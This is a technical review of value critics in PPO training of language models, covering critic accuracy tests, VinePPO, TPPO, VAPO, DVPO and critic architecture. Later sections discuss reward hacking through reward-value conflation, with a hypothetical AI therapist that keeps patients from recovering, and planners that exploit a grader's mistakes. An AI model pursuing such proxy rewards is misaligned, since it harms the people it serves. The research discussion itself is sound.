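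Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critics' explained variance against Monte Carlo values was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which they take as a sign of a well-trained critic. But the critics did poorly on closer tests. When a prediction counted as correct only if it fell within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value, accuracy started low and rose to only about 65%. The critics also often rated hopeless prefixes as promising and vice versa.

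They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random choice for most of training. Some of these comparisons must have been close to ties, because many steps barely affect the outcome. But ties can't be the main reason the critic failed, because estimates from only nine continuations identified the best step with high accuracy in the same test.

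The critic's error also grew as the response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied and require it to generalize. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that PPO diverged when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes responses more varied.

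### Why the predictions come out flat

Two other groups found critics that behave much like Critic A. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a policy built on Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained critics on its responses to mathematics problems. They compared the critics' predictions at about 5,000 prefixes with the average reward of 20 continuations from each prefix. On unseen data, the critic trained with λ = 1 was off by 0.161 on average. Predicting the mean reward of 40 responses to the same prompt at every prefix was off by 0.164. Training the critic on the test data itself lowered its error only to 0.152. Noise in the 20-continuation averages contributes to all three errors, which makes the critic's small advantage harder to judge, but its predictions clustered tightly around the mean of the 40 responses.

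Li and colleagues saw the same pattern during full PPO training of Qwen3-4B-Base. Monte Carlo values often changed sharply between neighbouring points of a response while the critic's predictions hardly changed. As training went on, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

Their explanation begins with the training target. At λ = 1 every prefix in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$, and the critic's loss on one response splits into two parts:

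$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation within the response. The true values still give the lowest loss when averaged over every possible continuation. But a long response is nearly always unique after its first few sentences, so the training data rarely shows the same prefix leading to both success and failure. The critic has to learn the differences in value from similar prefixes in other responses, and on any single response a flat prediction gives a lower loss.

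Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic on only three or four widely spaced positions per response. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4B model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8B model. With three randomly placed positions, the 4B model scored 36.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO, so using fewer positions doesn't by itself explain the gain.

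### Replacing the critic with fresh continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates during training. At each reasoning step, the current policy generates nine extra continuations, which are used only to estimate the value. The advantage of a step is the value estimate after it minus the estimate before it, plus any reward, and every token in the step gets that advantage.

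This is the λ = 0 formula with sampled values in place of the critic. Unlike a trained critic's systematic errors, the random errors in sampled values average out, so the advantage is unbiased even with one continuation per step. It can also be less noisy than the usual estimate. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a step. At λ = 1, even with a perfect critic, the step's tokens get an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the response succeeds. If each of the two chances is instead estimated from nine continuations, the advantage is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

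Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO for both models on both datasets, and the gap was wider on the harder MATH problems. Raising the number of continuations from one to three to nine improved accuracy each time. The price is slower training steps, as these figures for MATH show:

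| Model | Seconds per step, PPO | Seconds per step, VinePPO | Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

VinePPO also saves the memory a critic would need, about 112 GB for a 7B model and its optimizer. But a response with ten steps needs roughly 90 extra continuations, and the computation grows quickly for models that reason over thousands of tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method the same number of training responses per problem, but didn't count these extra continuations. The timings cover only PPO and VinePPO, so they don't show whether GRPO or RLOO would match VinePPO if they could use the same amount of computation by generating more responses.

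PPO and VinePPO differ in their advantage formulas as well as in the accuracy of their value estimates. The PPO runs used λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, while VinePPO takes the difference between neighbouring values. The paper treats the value estimates as the only difference and attributes the whole gap between the methods to them. Its conclusion that better credit assignment helps still seems right, because VinePPO's formula is safe to use only when the values are accurate. But the experiment doesn't measure how much a more accurate critic would help at λ = 1.

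The tests offer a reason why GRPO and RLOO can compete with PPO despite using a single baseline for the whole response. If the critic can hardly rank the steps, removing it should make little difference to training.

### A critic that adds up evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether critics at least predict the direction of change correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with an answer checker and λ = 1. At five points in training, they took eight responses to each of 64 prompts, marked nine positions in every response, and sampled 128 continuations from each position. They then checked whether the continuations' average reward and the critic's predictions changed in the same direction between neighbouring positions.

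The PPO critic ranked pairs of positions within a response correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. If the pairs are independent, the sampling error on the last figure is a little over one percentage point, so the critic probably became worse than chance. A critic whose predictions drift down as a response gets longer would score below 50% wherever the true values mostly drift up, but the paper doesn't investigate the cause. In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

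Wang and colleagues' remedy starts from how the value of a prefix changes when the policy adds a token. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of success and failure after token $a_t$:

$$\Pr(R=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\frac{V(s_t)\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \Pr(R=0\mid s_t,a_t)=\frac{(1-V(s_t))\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

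Dividing the first by the second removes the shared denominator. Taking logarithms, and writing $\mathrm{logit}\,V$ for $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, the log-odds of success, gives

$$\mathrm{logit}\,V(s_{t+1})-\mathrm{logit}\,V(s_t)=\log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}$$

The right-hand side measures how much more often the policy writes this token in responses that succeed than in those that fail. If the value is 0.5, and the token appears in 20% of the successes and 5% of the failures, the odds of success rise from 1 to 4 and the value rises to 0.8.

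An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. The TPPO critic outputs one number per position, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat V_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

Training compares every $\hat V_t$ with the final outcome $R$ using cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting probabilities. The number at position $i$ affects the prediction there and every later one, so its gradient is $\frac1T\sum_{t\ge i}(\hat V_t-R)$, which differs between positions even though they share one outcome. The method needs no extra continuations.

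The derivation alone doesn't prove that this design is better. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 can take this form, so an ordinary critic could represent the same predictions. The learned numbers also need not match the true ratios. The derivation requires a reward of 0 or 1, so it would need changes to work with a reward model's scores.

TPPO trained more accurate models than PPO or GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy was 41.6% with TPPO, 34.6% with PPO and 35.4% with GRPO. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it was 45.9%, 37.5% and 38.5%, respectively. On coding tasks, where the reward came from running the code, a 9B model scored 7.0 points higher with TPPO than with PPO.

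### Why did the policies improve so much?

These gains are hard to reconcile with a more controlled test in the same paper, in which Wang and colleagues froze the 8B policy and trained different critics on its responses. An ordinary critic with the cross-entropy loss got the direction of change right 50.7% of the time (95% interval 49.3 to 52.1), and the cumulative critic got it right 52.7% of the time (51.7 to 53.8). The two intervals overlap.

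The measure understates real differences. It includes every pair of positions whose Monte Carlo estimates differ, even when the difference is sampling noise, and no critic can beat 50% on the noisy pairs. If two thirds of the pairs were noise, a critic that judged every real change correctly would score only 67%. When Wang and colleagues kept only changes larger than one standard error, the scores were 51.1% and 53.9%. The gap between the scores also widened when the policy and critic trained together, to between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints, partly because the PPO critic got worse.

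The paper's other evidence is that the sign of the advantage was right 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO. This improvement reflects TPPO's bounded output and the mix of responses more than its judgement of individual steps. At λ = 1 the advantage is $R-\hat V_t$, so with a reward of 0 or 1, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives every token the sign of the outcome, no matter how badly the critic ranks the steps. The sign can disagree with the reference only if the critic predicts a value outside that range, as an ordinary critic can, or if all 128 continuations end the same way as the response, which makes the reference advantage exactly zero.

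Reduced noise is a more plausible explanation. At λ = 1, a critic's errors mainly add noise, and the mean squared advantage at a prefix is $V(1-V)+(\hat V-V)^2$. If the policy's chance of success $V$ is 2% and the critic's prediction $\hat V$ is 30%, the mean squared advantage is 0.098, five times the 0.020 that an exact prediction would give. A critic can avoid such errors by roughly estimating the chance of success, even if it can't identify which step changed it. TPPO's value estimates were closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position tested on competition problems, and its policy gradients were smaller.

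The cumulative design seems to help only in combination with the cross-entropy loss, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the design deserves most of the credit is less clear. With the usual squared-error loss, the cumulative critic deteriorated early and finished well below the others. An ordinary critic with cross-entropy and a bounded output also beat standard PPO, though by less than TPPO did.

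The critic's outputs are another reason to doubt its accuracy. Its first number, computed from the prompt, averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so it gave almost every problem a 49% chance of success before the policy wrote anything. Later numbers had a standard deviation of 0.002. At one standard deviation per token, moving a prediction from 50% to 90% would take about 1,000 tokens. Unless a few tokens have much larger numbers, this critic can't track a sudden drop in the chance of success like the one in the equation example. A starting value near 0.5 is also far too high for hard problems, and in bandit experiments an overestimated baseline kept the policy from committing early. TPPO's policies stayed varied for longer than PPO's, which is consistent with this effect, but nobody has tested the explanation.

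The baseline may also have been weak. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO raised the same Qwen3-8B-Base model's accuracy to 48.5% on nearly the same benchmarks, above TPPO's 45.9%. Accuracy before training was almost the same in the two papers, 23.6% and 23.1%, but the training problems were different. Choices unrelated to the critic's design can evidently change the result by more than 8.4 points.

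### The same problem in simulated robots

Critics had already failed this kind of test outside language models. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) studied PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated robots with programmed rewards. The critics fitted their training targets closely, even on data they had not seen, but on a walking task their estimates were off from the true value by about 50%. The targets were partly built from the critic's own earlier predictions, so fitting them closely didn't guarantee accurate values.

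Ilyas and colleagues then measured how much the critic reduced the noise in the policy gradient. A nearly exact value function, fitted to five million samples, reduced it far more than the critic. At the batch sizes used in practice, the critic was only slightly better than no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Small improvements in the gradient can evidently add up to a large difference over a training run, which makes TPPO's gains less surprising.

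Later work on similar control tasks suggests that fitting the critic better improves results. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) found that critics get stuck in poor solutions, and that searching slightly altered copies of the critic for a better one led to higher returns. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that true values often grow much faster than the critic's predictions as the policy improves. With more critic updates per round, a plain policy gradient without PPO's limits on each update matched or beat PPO on standard benchmarks. For language models, making the critic larger may not be enough to fix its errors, since *Bringing Value Models Back* found similar errors in critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

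## What goes wrong when a reward model and a value function are treated as the same thing?

A reward model and a critic usually have the same architecture, and in many systems the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. But the reward model scores a finished response, while the critic takes an unfinished response and predicts the score a particular policy will get by completing it.

Suppose an answer to a medical question breaks off after "The usual dose is". A reward model that treats this as a finished answer should score it low, because it is useless. A value function should predict the score the answer will get once the policy completes it, which may be high if the policy usually gets doses right, or low if it usually gets them wrong. Because that prediction depends on the policy, two policies that share a reward model can't in general share a value function. The score and the prediction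 have to agree only when the response is complete.

Researchers have used a reward model as an initial critic and a value model in place of a reward model.

### Why critics start as reward models

Stiennon and colleagues initialized their summarization critic with the reward model's weights, and noted that they could do this because the critic was separate from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT. They used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger ones could be unstable, which made them less suitable for initializing the critic. Lambert says InstructGPT made this initialization standard. The alternatives are to start from the supervised model with a new, random output layer or, less commonly, from a freshly initialized language model, which takes longer to train. *Tulu 3* (2024) initialized the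 critic from a reward model even where a checker supplied the reward, so a critic that started as a model of human preferences had to learn to predict correctness.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces the summarization work with a learned reward model, gives the usual reason for initializing the value function from the reward model: this warm start improves the first policy updates and reduces the policy's drift during training. This is plausible because a reward model, unlike a random output layer, has already learned what a good summary looks like.

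The same paper reports a reward model's output at every token of one summary. The first six tokens get between −4.5 and −7.0. The last few climb from −3.9 to −1.8 to 0.2, and the marker that ends the text gets 0.65. Only the output at the end marker is a meaningful score, because the human comparisons trained the model only at that marker. If the policy's summaries usually score about 0.65, a correct critic would predict roughly that from the first token onward. The copied critic would begin training with predictions about five points too low for most of the summary, a large error given that the scores of finished summaries have a standard deviation of only about 1.7.

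Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, pointed out the gap between scoring whole responses and giving feedback at every step. They trained a 7B chat model with a learned reward model and compared several ways to initialize the critic. Starting it from the reward model or from the supervised model gave similar results. Training the critic for a while before updating the policy made the run more stable, and they recommended this as a general practice. In their setting, a poorly initialized critic seemed to cause only temporary problems.

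### Responses that shrank for no reward

Yuan and colleagues found that initializing the critic from a reward model could ruin training when responses are long. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of written-out reasoning, then ran PPO with λ = 0.95 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and similar sources. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

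The checker scored only the final answer, so it did not reward responses for being short. Training also used no KL penalty, because the researchers considered the checker impossible to exploit the way policies exploit reward models. The remaining possible cause was the advantages, and when Yuan and colleagues plotted them by position, early tokens had the highest ones.

Yuan and colleagues trace the shortening of responses to a mismatch between the two models. A reward model gives less complete text lower scores, so a critic copied from it predicts higher values as the response goes on. Each new token then seems to improve the response. GAE adds up these apparent improvements over the tokens that follow, which gives early tokens large positive advantages. They conclude that the policy comes to favour early tokens and therefore writes shorter responses.

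Here the policy clearly learned something from the critic that did not raise the reward. The short responses scored worse with the checker, so rescoring them would not have explained the change.

### The part of the explanation that needs bootstrapping

The last step of the explanation doesn't follow as it stands. An error that depends only on a token's position is a function of the prefix, so by the baseline proof it drops out of the average update at λ = 1. Even at λ = 0.95, if every possible next token receives the same boost, none becomes more likely relative to the others. Responses can shrink only if tokens that shorten the text receive a bigger boost than tokens that lengthen it.

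Bootstrapping creates that difference. Suppose the policy can either stop now or write another 100 tokens, and it has an even chance of being right both ways, so the expected reward is 0. But the critic predicts −2 for any unfinished text.

- If the policy stops, an average reward of 0 replaces the prediction of −2, and the expected advantage is +2.
- If it continues, the prediction stays at −2 for now. The gain of 2 arrives 100 tokens later, and GAE multiplies it by $0.95^{100}$, or 0.006. The expected advantage is about +0.01.

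Training therefore pushes hard toward stopping, although stopping earns no extra reward. At λ = 1 both advantages are +2 and the effects cancel. A policy rarely stops in the middle of its reasoning, but the same calculation favours any token that makes the text look closer to complete, such as one in a phrase that announces the answer. The critic's prediction rises sharply at that token, which gets credit for the whole increase.

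At λ = 1, the bad start would still add noise, as any baseline error does, although subtracting the batch's mean advantage removes the part of the error that all tokens share. Learning should therefore be slow and erratic, but without a consistent bias toward short answers.

The low λ also delays the critic's recovery. For a prefix $T-t$ tokens from the end, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the critic's training target. With λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens and practically zero at 1,000. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own inaccurate predictions. If the critic had to learn each prefix separately, information about the reward would move back roughly 20 tokens per round of training and take about 400 rounds to cross an 8,000-token response. A network generalizes between prefixes, so the real delay is probably shorter, but the policy can collapse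 quickly.

This account may also explain why Zheng and colleagues saw no lasting damage. Chat responses are usually far shorter than solutions to competition mathematics problems, and their method included a KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. A direct test would be to train with an unprepared reward-model critic and λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, but Yuan and colleagues did not include that run.

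### Preparing the critic before the policy moves

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. The first was value pretraining, in which they froze the starting policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the observed rewards (λ = 1) until it fitted them well. The loss dropped quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the quick drop as the critic finding the right range and the slow one as it learning which tokens mattered. The second change was to use λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the policy. Their proof that using separate values can't add bias fails, but the method can still work if pretraining leaves the critic accurate enough.

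These are their results on AIME with a context limit of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic copied from a reward model | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO, no critic | none | 35.8% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 1 | 29.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the first score comes from a run with an 8,000-token limit and the second from a run with a 16,000-token limit. When both runs are limited to 8,000 tokens, the score rises from 5.6 to 41.9. GRPO scored 38.9 with the 16,000-token limit.

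The experiments leave some gaps. The run labelled as lacking separate λ settings matches the λ = 1 run on three of the four reported scores, so it is probably the same configuration. If so, it shows what the policy gains from a λ slightly below 1 but does not test the effect of training the critic with 0.95. No run uses separate settings without pretraining. The amount of pretraining seems to matter. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps, but with so few exam problems, the five-point drop could be chance.

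Surprisingly, once the critic had been pretrained, relying on it a little gained 12 points over using it only as a baseline (λ = 1). Qi and colleagues found the reverse, with training becoming unstable at λ = 0.99. Both experiments used checkers on mathematics problems. Relying on the critic introduces a bias that grows with the critic's errors, so presumably the bias was worth accepting in one setup but not in the other.

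Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, supplied the missing run. They started from Qwen2.5-32B without supervised fine-tuning, again with a checker as the reward, and made seven changes to PPO. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024. Ordinary PPO scored 5, and DAPO, a critic-free method, scored 50. Then they removed one change at a time:

| Change removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 |
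| Separate λ settings | 33 |
| λ that depends on response length | 45 |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Sixteen responses per prompt | 55 |

The three largest losses come from changes to value estimation. Without pretraining, the policy collapsed as it had under ordinary PPO, even though the critic was then training with λ = 1. Correct targets evidently did not help soon enough, because the policy was already using the critic's predictions at its first update. The stopping example shows the effect of relying on such predictions.

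The length-dependent setting is new in *VAPO*. For a response of $l$ tokens it is

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

which gives 0.95 at 400 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. Yue and colleagues introduced it because, with a fixed 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has almost no weight. But their formula doesn't bring the reward to the start of a response either. Its weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, for any long response. What changes is how far GAE looks ahead, which becomes about 5% of the response instead of about 20 tokens. Early tokens still learn almost entirely from the critic.

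*VAPO* therefore suggests that a well-prepared critic can guide the early part of a long response. This is hard to reconcile with the tests in which critics ranked reasoning steps little better than chance. The paper doesn't test its critic that way, so the gain may come more from steadier updates than from good judgement about individual steps.

### Using a value model instead of a reward model

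*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite substitution, replacing the reward model with a value model. Its method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), trains the value model once on existing responses, then freezes it and uses it to guide the policy without further critic training.

The value model predicts the final score after each token. A forecast has to be about some policy, so the model also reads a sample of the policy's answers to unrelated questions, which should reveal how that policy tends to behave. Training uses bootstrapping and reduces the squared gap between neighbouring predictions,

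$$\big(q_t-(r_t+q_{t+1})\big)^2$$

where $q_t$ is the score that the model predicts once the policy has written the token at position $t$. PPO then uses the frozen prediction itself as the token's advantage.

Huang and colleagues justify this by arguing that training a value model directly on preference labels should lose no information. In RLHF, people usually label a fixed set of comparisons before reinforcement learning starts. The reward model learns about preferences only from those labels, and a critic learns about them only from the reward model. Huang and colleagues support the argument with a lemma. If the values derived from the reward model and those from the pretrained value model are both close to the current policy's true values, the two resulting policy gradients are also close, and the difference between them goes to zero as the errors in the values do.

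The lemma is correct, since two estimates that are both close to the truth must be close to each other. But it assumes that a frozen model stays close to the truth as the policy changes, which is most of what is in dispute. An ordinary critic gets new information during training because it is trained on the current policy's completions and the reward model's scores for them. The paper argues that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on the policy. This is true of a finished response, but the value of a prefix depends on how the policy will complete it. An ambitious opening has little value if the policy can't carry it through, and gains value once training has taught the policy how.

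The sample of the policy's answers could in principle handle this, but the paper doesn't isolate the sample's effect, and elsewhere it describes the value model as independent of any policy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest refreshing the model periodically.

The results are respectable all the same. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, the scores were:

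| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, after supervised fine-tuning | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |

DVPO also used 23% to 34% less memory per GPU than PPO and took 32% to 43% less time per step. The training signal in all these runs was a preference score, and despite the paper's title, some of the scores came from a reward model. An existing reward model called UltraRM labelled the value model's training data for the two Instruct models, while the data for the other two came with numerical ratings. In a side comparison, a Mistral value model trained directly on pairs, with +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, picked the better response 67.9% of the time, against 64.5% for the one trained on scores.

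Other evidence in the paper is weaker because it comes from a reward model's task, choosing between finished responses written by various models. Averaged over a response's tokens, the Llama 3 8B value model's predictions identified the better of two responses 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the critic from a PPO run. Huang and colleagues conclude that their model estimates values more accurately. But a PPO critic has to forecast how its own policy's unfinished responses will turn out, which this test doesn't measure.

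One example suggests that the token-level predictions are noisy. In a response that begins "Beijing is not an island", the prediction is 0.21 after "not", −0.46 after "an" and −0.15 after "island". A true value function changes little when the policy writes a word it was very likely to write, because the previous prediction already accounted for that word. Yet the largest change in the sequence comes at "an", which is fairly predictable there.

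Freezing the value model also removes a safeguard. In ordinary PPO, when the policy drifts into text that the critic overrates, the reward model's scores are lower than the critic predicted, and training lowers the critic's predictions. DVPO never makes this correction, so only the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves toward whichever next token the frozen model rates highest.

### When promising states earn reward

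Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when value leaks into the reward itself. Their paper is theoretical and has no language-model experiments. A state can have high value only because it leads to reward later. A reward function that pays for such a state treats a means as an end. In their definition, a reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, up to a constant shift and a positive rescaling,

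$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value function of the best policy, and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation.

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. There the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

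With $M=100$ and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns 99. The best policy therefore averages 0.97 per step. Staying in the instrumental state averages −1, the worst result possible. But that state has a high value because an agent that reaches it has skipped a wait of 100 steps, worth about 97.

| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Reward with β = 0.03 |
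|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

With 3% conflation, a full round earns 1.94 + 99.97 over 102 steps, or about 1.00 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1.94 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore stays there forever and gets the worst possible true result. With these numbers, the agent switches to staying at a β of just over 2%.

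Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in this example for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, once $M$ is large enough and ε small enough. They expect trouble more widely when the agent can't often visit the highly rewarding states but can often visit other states that have high value and give well-below-average reward. They haven't proved this in general, and they think their definition is probably too strict for real reward functions.

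Ordinary reward learning can conflate reward with value. The standard method assumes that people comparing fragments of behaviour judge only what happened inside each fragment, but they may also count what they expect it to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, the fragments are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer fragments, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. The paper cites an Atari agent, trained on a learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge, that climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

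Annotators in preference fine-tuning normally compare complete responses, so this problem is less likely. But a reply can also be one part of a longer conversation, and people may prefer it for where it seems to lead. One of the paper's hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between professional transcripts. The learned reward is high when the therapist gets a patient to resist a compulsion briefly, which is a step toward recovery. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist keeps repeating that first step.

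If a system used the critic's prediction as the reward at every token, the policy would learn to write text that stays promising and never concludes. A hundred tokens with a predicted value of 0.8 would add up to a reward of 80, compared with a final reward of 1 for finishing. A PPO critic also gives promising states high values, but it doesn't have to cause this failure, because GAE credits a token with the change in the critic's prediction. The policy therefore gets credit for reaching a promising state only once, however long it stays there.

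DVPO uses the level of the prediction, but it avoids the worst of the problem because each token's update includes only the prediction at that token, with no sum over later ones. A milder form could remain, in which the frozen model assigns a delaying sentence as high a value as real progress because the policies it was trained on always finished eventually. The length limit and the KL penalty would restrain this, and the paper reports no sign of it.

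### Would a critic hold the system's values?

Some alignment researchers expect advanced systems to keep using a critic after training, but they disagree about whether the critic would then contain the system's desires. In the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes describes a possible AI in which one component proposes thoughts and plans, a learned value function judges them, and the system pursues what the value function rates highly. On this view, the critic comes close to containing the system's desires, and a central danger is that its ratings come to differ from the reward that trained it.

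Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained system need not seek reward. In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), Turner objects to designs in which one component searches for plans that another will grade highly, because a strong search will find the grader's mistakes. If this objection is right, designers should avoid making the critic's ratings the system's goal, and could instead spread values across everything that influences a decision.

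The disagreement is partly about architecture. If a system uses a critic to choose each action, changing the critic's ratings changes what the system does next, including in situations that training never covered. It is then reasonable to call those ratings part of the system's values, though a high rating may reflect a means rather than an end. In the three-state example, a perfectly accurate critic rates the instrumental state 97 and the terminal goal 99, so anyone who inferred the agent's goals from the ratings would badly misjudge those goals.

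Once developers discard a standard PPO critic, the deployed policy can't use it. The critic's ratings still affect the policy, but only through the changes that training made to its weights. If the critic underrated unfinished text, the policy may answer too soon, but it doesn't have to compare options by how finished they look. The policy might also have learned to make similar forecasts internally, and deleting the critic would not remove those. Systems that keep the critic to guide text generation, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues did, are an intermediate case because the policy still proposes the words but the critic directly affects which ones appear.

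## Do the critic's size, output and training target matter?

Most critics are a second copy of the language model with a different last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. A critic has a value head there instead, which outputs one number:

$$V_\phi(s_t)=w^\top h_t+b$$

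Here $h_t$ is the hidden state for the prefix $s_t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights. *T1* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a separate full-size copy of this kind as its critic, with a learning rate 15 times the policy's.

The critic's output head is tiny, but it starts untrained and can dominate early training. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for a 35-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks where a checker gave a reward of 1 or −1. Over the first ten updates, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for more than 99% of the squared length of the gradient. When they started the head with much smaller random weights, the average loss over the first 20 updates fell from 0.72 to 0.45, and the final loss fell from 0.24 to 0.21. With the larger weights, the average early loss was higher than the 0.5 the critic would have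 got by always predicting 0. The layout of the output layer can matter too. The cumulative critic of Wang and colleagues trained less stably when separate heads produced its starting value and its later changes.

### Shared or separate weights

The policy and the critic can share all but their last layers, which saves the memory and computation of a second network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes both shared and separate networks as current practice. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two on summarization, using a learned reward model, and separate networks did better.

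If the policy and critic share weights and the critic's loss updates them, that loss pushes the policy toward hidden states that make values easy to predict. The baseline proof covers only the critic's influence through the advantages, and nothing cancels this additional influence, even at λ = 1.

A compromise is to let the critic use the policy's hidden state but stop the critic's gradient at the head. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a navigation system for industrial robots, does this because a second network would require a lot of computing resources and because the policy and critic losses interfere, particularly while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the rewards. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) also blocks the gradient for language-model agents. The version that needs the least computation is a comparison critic in *TRIAGE* (2026), which consists of one linear layer with a few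 thousand weights on a frozen network. These designs protect the policy from the critic's gradient, but they limit the critic to information the hidden state already contains.

### Does a larger critic predict better?

*Bringing Value Models Back* tested this with the policy frozen, so that every critic had the same values to learn. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, working on mathematics problems graded by an answer checker. The researchers trained ordinary critics of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each size, they used ten random seeds and tuned the learning rate and the amount of training. They compared the critics' predictions at 14,190 prefixes with the average reward of 16 continuations from each prefix.

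The critic's error was about the same at every size, but it varied widely between seeds at a given size. Noise in the continuations can't explain the flat result, because it adds at most 0.016 to the mean squared error. An ordinary critic's error on these problems was 0.067, so a better critic's error could have been much lower.

Larger critics did better in other experiments. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained an 8B policy on mathematics with checker-based rewards, using pairs of critics from 0.6B to 8B. The policy's best accuracy rose steadily with the critics' size. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), also with checkable rewards, explained variance fell when smaller critics replaced policy-sized ones. Shen and colleagues report a lower and steadier training loss for a 397B critic than for a 35B one.

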